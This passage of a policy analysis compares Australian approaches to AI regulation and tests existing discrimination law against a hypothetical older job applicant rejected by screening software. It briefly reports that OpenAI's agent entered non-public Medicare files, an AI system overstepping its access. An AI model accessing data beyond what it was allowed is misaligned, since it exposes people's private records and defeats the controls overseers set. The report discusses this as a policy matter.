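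Davis and colleagues proposed estimating the total harm from AI failures from how widely organisations use AI for important decisions, how often it fails or is misused, and how much harm results. They did not attempt the calculation. They did have some evidence of poor oversight, since auditors found that the Australian Taxation Office was using 43 AI models and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them. HTI recommended that the government commission independent modelling of the harms. The Productivity Commission's reviewers would need much the same information to measure the additional risk from each use of AI, so both sides had reason to want this work done first.

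### Which course creates more uncertainty?

Both sides said their approach would give businesses more certainty. The Productivity Commission thought untested general rules would create more uncertainty. It quoted Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, which said financial firms already follow extensive rules, many of which apply when they use AI. HTI replied that delay also causes uncertainty, because firms hold back from investing when they don't know what the law will require.

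HTI supported its case with a joint paper from the e61 Institute, an economic research body. In *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) collected no new data but drew on existing economic research, which associates policy uncertainty with lower investment and employment. They argued that this effect should matter for AI because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work long before they see a return, and cannot easily recover the money if the rules change. They then compared permissive, prescriptive and technology-neutral regulation in a table, judging how each would affect the ways AI might raise productivity.

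Their comparison favours the technology-neutral approach. A permissive government might encourage rapid adoption at first, but harm could provoke sudden restrictions, and the states might pass conflicting laws. Detailed AI rules would be clear at first but could soon become outdated, and would burden small firms most. They concluded that technology-neutral law "can offer greater regulatory certainty" if regulators have enough money and apply the law consistently. These are reasonable judgements, but the paper does not test them. HTI, which drew on the paper before publication, was more confident in its submission, saying that the research had "found" this approach to be the most conducive to productivity.

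The paper is also weak support for framework legislation, which it never mentions. Brennan and colleagues accepted that some reform might have to be technology-specific, but only where there was a strong case for it. They criticised the prescriptive approach partly because it would create a new class of technology-specific rules on top of existing ones. HTI's framework would be more flexible, but it would still apply because someone uses AI. On this point the paper is at least as close to the Productivity Commission as to HTI's submission.

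Brennan and colleagues cite some evidence that a rise in economic uncertainty does more harm than an equal fall does good. If that holds for regulation, they wrote, the priority may be to avoid the prospect of large adverse changes for business. A government could do so by promising not to pass a general AI law, or by passing a moderate one and leaving it alone, and either would be better than leaving proposals half-finished.

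HTI also cited a poll for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, in which 61% of Australians favoured a balanced but firm approach to regulating AI. When the pollsters removed that option, 64% supported strict regulation. The public evidently wants some kind of rules, but the poll doesn't show whether a gap analysis should come first.

In response to the idea of working in parallel, the Productivity Commission said that guardrails of the kind proposed in 2024 would have been designed without the results of the gap analyses, so they could not have made clear how they fitted with other regulation. HTI's model deals with part of this problem by letting other laws depart from the defaults. But Parliament would have to know where to make those exceptions, which the gap analyses are meant to show. Parliament could limit any overlap by passing the framework but delaying its start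 in industries still under review.

### HTI's warning and the events of 2026

Davis and colleagues warned that a passive government would let external events determine its reforms, and that laws written hastily after a crisis tend to be bad. They cited the government's responses to a data breach at the telecommunications company Optus in 2022, to the publication of private messages in 2024, and to violent material on social media in 2019. Their sources were news reports and government announcements, which show that ministers acted quickly but not that the resulting laws worked badly.

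HTI was nevertheless fairly positive about government policy at the end of 2025. On 25 November, in a statement from the Human Technology Institute (2025), Santow welcomed the new AI Safety Institute as an important opportunity to act on the community's concerns. When he and Davis responded to the National AI Plan the next month, Davis said that it "uses all the right language", according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, but warned that people could remain exposed to harm unless reform followed. In its own statement on the plan, the Human Technology Institute (2025) urged quick action on privacy and asked how the government would support regulators, but did not mention framework legislation or the guardrails that the government had dropped.

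Ministers then used HTI's arguments to defend having no general AI law. In *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, credited HTI and others with showing that unpredictable policy is more dangerous than slow policy. He called the National AI Plan the government's main tool for providing certainty. He said a single AI Act could be out of date as soon as it passed, and a central authority might duplicate existing regulators' work or let them neglect their own responsibilities. In early May 2026, he was still explaining why there was no single AI regulator, as MLex reported in *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

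Six months later the government announced an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's agent had entered both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes. HTI's prediction that events would drive reform was therefore largely right. The safety duties came within weeks of the government learning about the breach, and were not among the standards it had described in July. The reversal was only partial, because existing regulators remain responsible for most uses of AI.

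It is too early to judge the other half of the warning, that hasty law will be bad law, because the safety duties were still proposals in late November 2026 and there was some time to improve them. No one can tell whether earlier guardrails would have prevented the breach. They might have required OpenAI to test its models more thoroughly, but a test could still have missed what the agent would do.

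A dispute in June 2026 gives the Human Technology Institute (HTI) a better example of the risks of delay. A bill before Parliament would authorise automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disability. According to its *Our recent policy submissions*, HTI told a Senate committee that the scope of this automation was unprecedented, and asked for amendments to protect human oversight and people's right to a meaningful review. It also compared the bill to Robodebt. The Robodebt Royal Commission had already made recommendations, so the government did not need another gap analysis to know that safeguards were missing.

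## Can people harmed by AI rely on existing law?

HTI's presumption of liability would help people who can already show that a decision made with AI was unlawful, but many may be unable to show this. The Productivity Commission reports that Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, writing on behalf of ADM+S in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is "extremely difficult". They wanted Parliament to pass an overarching AI statute so that existing laws could work.

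Sheard and colleagues also complained that the interim report of August 2025 disregarded many recent findings by regulators, government departments and law reform bodies, and research on who bears the risks of AI. The complaint has some merit, because reviewers had already documented many gaps. But Parliament can often close a documented gap with a small amendment to one law, so the case for a general statute depends on the argument about complexity and opacity.

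That argument combines several problems. Someone harmed by an AI system has to find out that an organisation used one, get evidence of how it worked, prove that it caused the harm, and identify who is legally responsible. Failing at any of these steps can defeat a claim, and the problems do not all have the same remedy.

### The rejected bookkeeper

The 56-year-old bookkeeper whose application a screening program rejected might rely on the federal Age Discrimination Act 2004, which forbids employers to discriminate against job applicants because of their age. Sheard (2022), in *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm*, examined how Australian discrimination law, as it stood in May 2021, would apply to hiring software. At that time, no Australian court had heard a case about discrimination by any algorithm.

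The bookkeeper first has to find out about the program. Sheard found no law requiring employers to tell applicants that a program will screen them, to explain how it works, or to keep records of its decisions. The new duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies fills only part of that gap. According to the Law Society of NSW's *Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), a letter to the Law Council, the policies will have to list the kinds of personal information involved. She might therefore learn that the program uses work history, but she would not learn her own score or whether the program rejects older people more often.

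She would then need evidence, most of which the employer and the software company hold. Vendors usually treat their models as commercial secrets. She would probably also have to pay a statistician or technical expert. Sheard found no accepted test for whether an algorithm discriminates. The International Organization for Standardization published methods for measuring bias in November 2021, but these do not define how much bias is unlawful.

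What she has to prove depends on the kind of discrimination she alleges. For direct discrimination, she must show that the employer treated her less favourably than it would have treated someone of a different age in similar circumstances, and did so because of her age. The Act also covers less favourable treatment because of a characteristic that people of her age generally have. If the program marked her down for graduating in 1991, she could reasonably argue that it used that year as a stand-in for age. Sheard thought that more remote signals, such as a postcode or particular words in a CV, would be unlikely to qualify.

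The Act also refers to discrimination by a "person", which software is not. The rules that make employers liable for the acts of others cover directors, employees and agents, but not programs. In 2018 the Full Federal Court held that an automated tax letter was not a "decision" under tax legislation, because it involved no human mental process. That case concerned a different statute, but it suggests that a court might also read "person" literally. Sheard avoids the problem by treating the employer's own use of a biased program as the discriminatory act.

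Even then, the bookkeeper must prove that the employer acted because of her age. In *Purvis v New South Wales* (2003), about a school that expelled a pupil with a disability, the High Court's judges used two different tests. The majority looked for the "true basis" of the decision, so an employer might escape liability by showing that it adopted the program to save time and money. The minority asked why the person was treated that way, and courts have since widely used their test. Sheard argued that under this test, the employer could be liable without knowing that the program was biased.

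A claim of indirect discrimination suits the bookkeeper better. She would have to show that the employer imposed a requirement that disadvantages people of her age. The employer would then have to prove that the requirement was reasonable. The requirement could be a minimum score. The Full Federal Court accepted that approach in 2012, when two workers with intellectual disabilities challenged the assessment that determined their wages. Sheard thought the focus on outcomes avoids many problems caused by opaque software. She also warned that lawyers widely regard indirect discrimination as very hard to prove, and that the High Court had considered only four such cases.

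The bookkeeper would still need to know how many older and younger applicants passed. Australian law sets no threshold for disadvantage. American guidelines treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. So if half of the younger applicants passed, a pass rate below 40% for older applicants would be a warning sign.

If she could show a disadvantage, the court would weigh it against the employer's reasons. An employer with thousands of applications can easily justify some automation, but would find it harder to justify a score that has little to do with bookkeeping. Sheard left open whether an employer could rely on the vendor's assurance that the program was fair.

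Existing law therefore does cover this harm, at least through indirect discrimination. The bookkeeper's biggest practical obstacle is getting the figures.

### What recruiters told Sheard

Employers may know little more about the software than applicants do. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia between March 2022 and March 2023. Eighteen were recruiters, 13 of whom had used AI hiring systems. The others were two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of a large AI developer. She also analysed documents from two vendors, HireVue and Sapia.

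Two of the recruiters had asked whether their software put applicants with accents at a disadvantage. The vendor assured them it did not, but gave no evidence. HireVue's own figures give reason to doubt this. Its system transcribes video interviews before scoring them, and the transcripts have an average error rate below 10% for English speakers in the United States and 22% for non-native speakers from China. HireVue trained the scoring model on thousands of interviews rated by human experts, but only 6% of those applicants came from Australia and New Zealand, and the data included no First Nations Australians.

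Sheard identified six sources of discrimination: the training data, stand-ins for protected characteristics, how employers set up the software, new structural barriers, failure to adjust tests for people with disability, and deliberate misuse. Some involve little sophisticated AI. For example, recruiters could exclude people like the bookkeeper without mentioning age by filtering LinkedIn applicants by year of graduation or years of experience.

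One careers coach described a student with autism who had excellent grades but had failed about 23 automated tests. The coach also said that when several employers use the same vendor's personality assessment, they may share one score, which the applicant cannot try to improve for 12 months. An applicant rejected by one manager can usually hope for better luck with the next, but not when both employers rely on the same score.

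In an American case that Sheard cited, the tutoring company iTutorGroup allegedly programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. It agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants. The federal employment regulator brought the case, and it had resources that a single rejected applicant would not have.

Sheard's study is good evidence that these risks exist in Australia, but it does not measure how often they lead to discrimination. The sample was small, she found participants partly through her own contacts, and they sometimes described what could go wrong rather than what they had seen. The tools may also have changed since 2023. Jensz (2025), in *Lawyers blast government delay to AI regulation*, overstated the study's findings by reporting that Sheard had found hiring systems contributing to "widespread discrimination". The Guardian's *Use of AI could worsen racism and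 sexism in Australia* (2025) more cautiously reported only that applicants with an accent or a disability risked discrimination.

The risks could still affect many people. Jensz cited a 2025 index in which about 61% of Australian organisations used AI extensively or moderately in recruitment. Sheard (2025), in *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem*, asked whether to ban such software until the government regulates it.

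### Would the guardrails have helped?

The mandatory guardrails would have given the bookkeeper some of what she lacks.

| What she needs | Position under existing law | Guardrail duties that might help |
|---|---|---|
| To know that software screened her | A general statement in the privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | Telling people about decisions made with AI |
| Evidence of how it treats older applicants | No duty on the employer to test for bias or keep records | Testing, record-keeping and independent assessment |
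| Proof of unlawful discrimination | Mostly up to her, though the employer must justify an indirect requirement | Test results could be evidence, but the legal test would not change |
| Someone who is liable | Unclear for direct discrimination; probably the employer for indirect discrimination | Sharing information along the supply chain would show who did what, but not who is liable |

Testing would probably have helped her most, if it covered bias against older applicants. The guardrails would not have entitled her to see the results. Once she sued, she could have asked a court to order the employer to hand them over, but a court can do this only if the tests have been run.

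The Productivity Commission replied to ADM+S that any single solution to liability problems would be too rigid. The bookkeeper's case shows one way the guardrails could have fallen short, because none of them would have settled whether an employer is responsible for what its software does or which of the High Court's tests applies.

In 2022, Sheard preferred to address that problem by amending discrimination law. Migration law already treats certain decisions by a computer program as the minister's own, and a similar rule could treat a hiring program's decisions as the employer's. The employer would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions, such as having the program audited, and the vendor could be liable for helping the employer discriminate. The Productivity Commission recommends this kind of targeted amendment, which is much narrower than the general statute Sheard later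 supported with her ADM+S colleagues.

The reply is less convincing on proof. The bookkeeper lacks notice and records, and someone whose loan application was refused by a bank's software might lack them too. The law on lending differs from the law on hiring, but the missing information is much the same. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that the "black box" nature of AI might make it harder to prove what caused a harm. It left the details to the gap analyses, which doesn't help people who need evidence before those reviews are finished. A single law would be simpler if the reviews each recommended similar duties to notify people, test software and keep records.

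Parliament could deal with some of this through technology-neutral law. It could require employers to record how they select applicants, whether a manager or a program does the selecting, or let courts presume discrimination when an employer cannot explain a rejection. A duty to test for bias is harder to write in neutral terms, because an employer can run 10,000 trial applications through a program but not past a human recruiter.

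### The legal profession's views

The legal profession's bodies had more faith in existing law than ADM+S did. The Law Society of NSW supported using the current framework and treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort. It argued that the government should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and should look for overlapping rules as well as gaps. For example, it suggested that the duty to disclose automated decisions might already cover information about an AI system's inputs, which would make a further rule unnecessary. Checking for overlap is sensible, but a privacy policy that lists the kinds of data an employer uses would not include the pass rates the bookkeeper needs.

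Sheard's analysis of indirect discrimination provides a better argument for the Law Society's position. The law already applies to results, it can require employers to justify a scoring system, and the 2012 wages case shows that judges can apply it to a new kind of assessment without new legislation. A general AI statute would add little to those principles. But this argument holds only for people who can get the evidence.

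The Law Society of NSW was also willing to see some high-risk uses banned, and suggested the European Union's prohibitions as a guide. One of these bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. If software that scores job applicants' facial expressions were banned, for instance, applicants would not have to prove that it had treated them unfairly. Such a ban would be specific to AI, so even the Law Society's defence of existing law has limits.

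The Law Council of Australia, in its submission of 29 September 2025, supported gap analyses and preferred targeted legislation to a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed any pause on the mandatory guardrails. It wanted the government to pursue them "as a priority" because the technology was changing quickly and spreading across the economy. The Productivity Commission understated this opposition by recording it as a reservation. The Law Council also agreed that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, and the Productivity Commission put the guardrails in that category. The Law Council's position is consistent only if it saw the guardrails as a targeted measure for high-risk uses.

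Weatherall, Flew and colleagues (2025) at the University of Sydney objected to treating data and digital technology as merely technical or economic matters, and wrote that policy has to fit their social and institutional setting. Kimberlee Weatherall also co-wrote the ADM+S submission.

### The Human Rights Commission's position

The Human Rights Commission wanted more than the legal profession's bodies did. On 18 August 2025, its Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, called for an Australian AI Act. *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* (Finlay, 2025) proposed that the Act impose the guardrails on high-risk uses, prohibit uses with unacceptable risks and require human oversight. Finlay thought new laws should complement existing ones, but warned that the need for a gap analysis "must not become an excuse for inaction", citing the "cripplingly slow" pace of privacy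 reform.

Treasurer Jim Chalmers announced a gap analysis after that month's economic roundtable. Finlay told Jensz that people were suffering real harm while the government consulted, and that at some point it has to stop consulting and act.

Her strongest argument, which she made to The Guardian, is that biased software is especially dangerous when people defer to it, because discrimination can become so entrenched that they are unaware of it. Individual complaints are a poor remedy for harm that people don't notice, and she recommended testing and auditing for bias. Some of her other examples help her case less. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it produced offensive content, and Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that disadvantaged women. These are good reasons to test software before release, but both companies acted without an AI Act once they knew about the problem.

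The Australian Human Rights Commission made two related submissions in September 2025. In *Use of automated decision making by government* (2025), addressed to the Attorney-General's Department, it renewed the 2021 calls for human rights assessments, notice and reasons when agencies automate decisions, and for an independent AI commissioner. In *Thematic report on AI and racial discrimination* (2025), submitted to a United Nations special rapporteur, it also supported a right to reasons, because opaque systems make it hard for people to understand or challenge decisions.

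A right to reasons would help the bookkeeper more than a privacy policy, because the reasons would concern her own application. If the employer admitted that her graduation year had counted against her, she would have good evidence of direct discrimination. But one explanation would not reveal a pattern across thousands of applications, so she would still need the results of testing for an indirect discrimination claim.

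In *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, Finlay (2026) responded to the Prime Minister's July 2026 announcement. She called the Office of AI and the planned national standards a welcome step, but said that human rights were missing. She wanted the government to ask who is accountable when something goes wrong, and whether people can understand and challenge decisions that affect them, such as whether they get a job interview.

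Rita Matulionyte, an associate professor of law at Macquarie University, also thought the announcement left much to do. In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (2026), she called the office and standards a good starting point but wanted more leadership on risks such as deepfakes and unsafe health apps. She disputed Albanese's claim that Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into a single national framework, because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

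Matulionyte was less critical of the decision not to legislate the guardrails, which she thought was in line with international trends. The European Union had proposed weakening parts of its Act and had postponed some deadlines, South Korea's rules were much less strict, and Japan had chosen voluntary guidance. She said the European Union made its changes to encourage innovation, after developers complained that strict rules were slowing them down. These changes do not show that people in those countries find it any easier to prove a claim under older laws.
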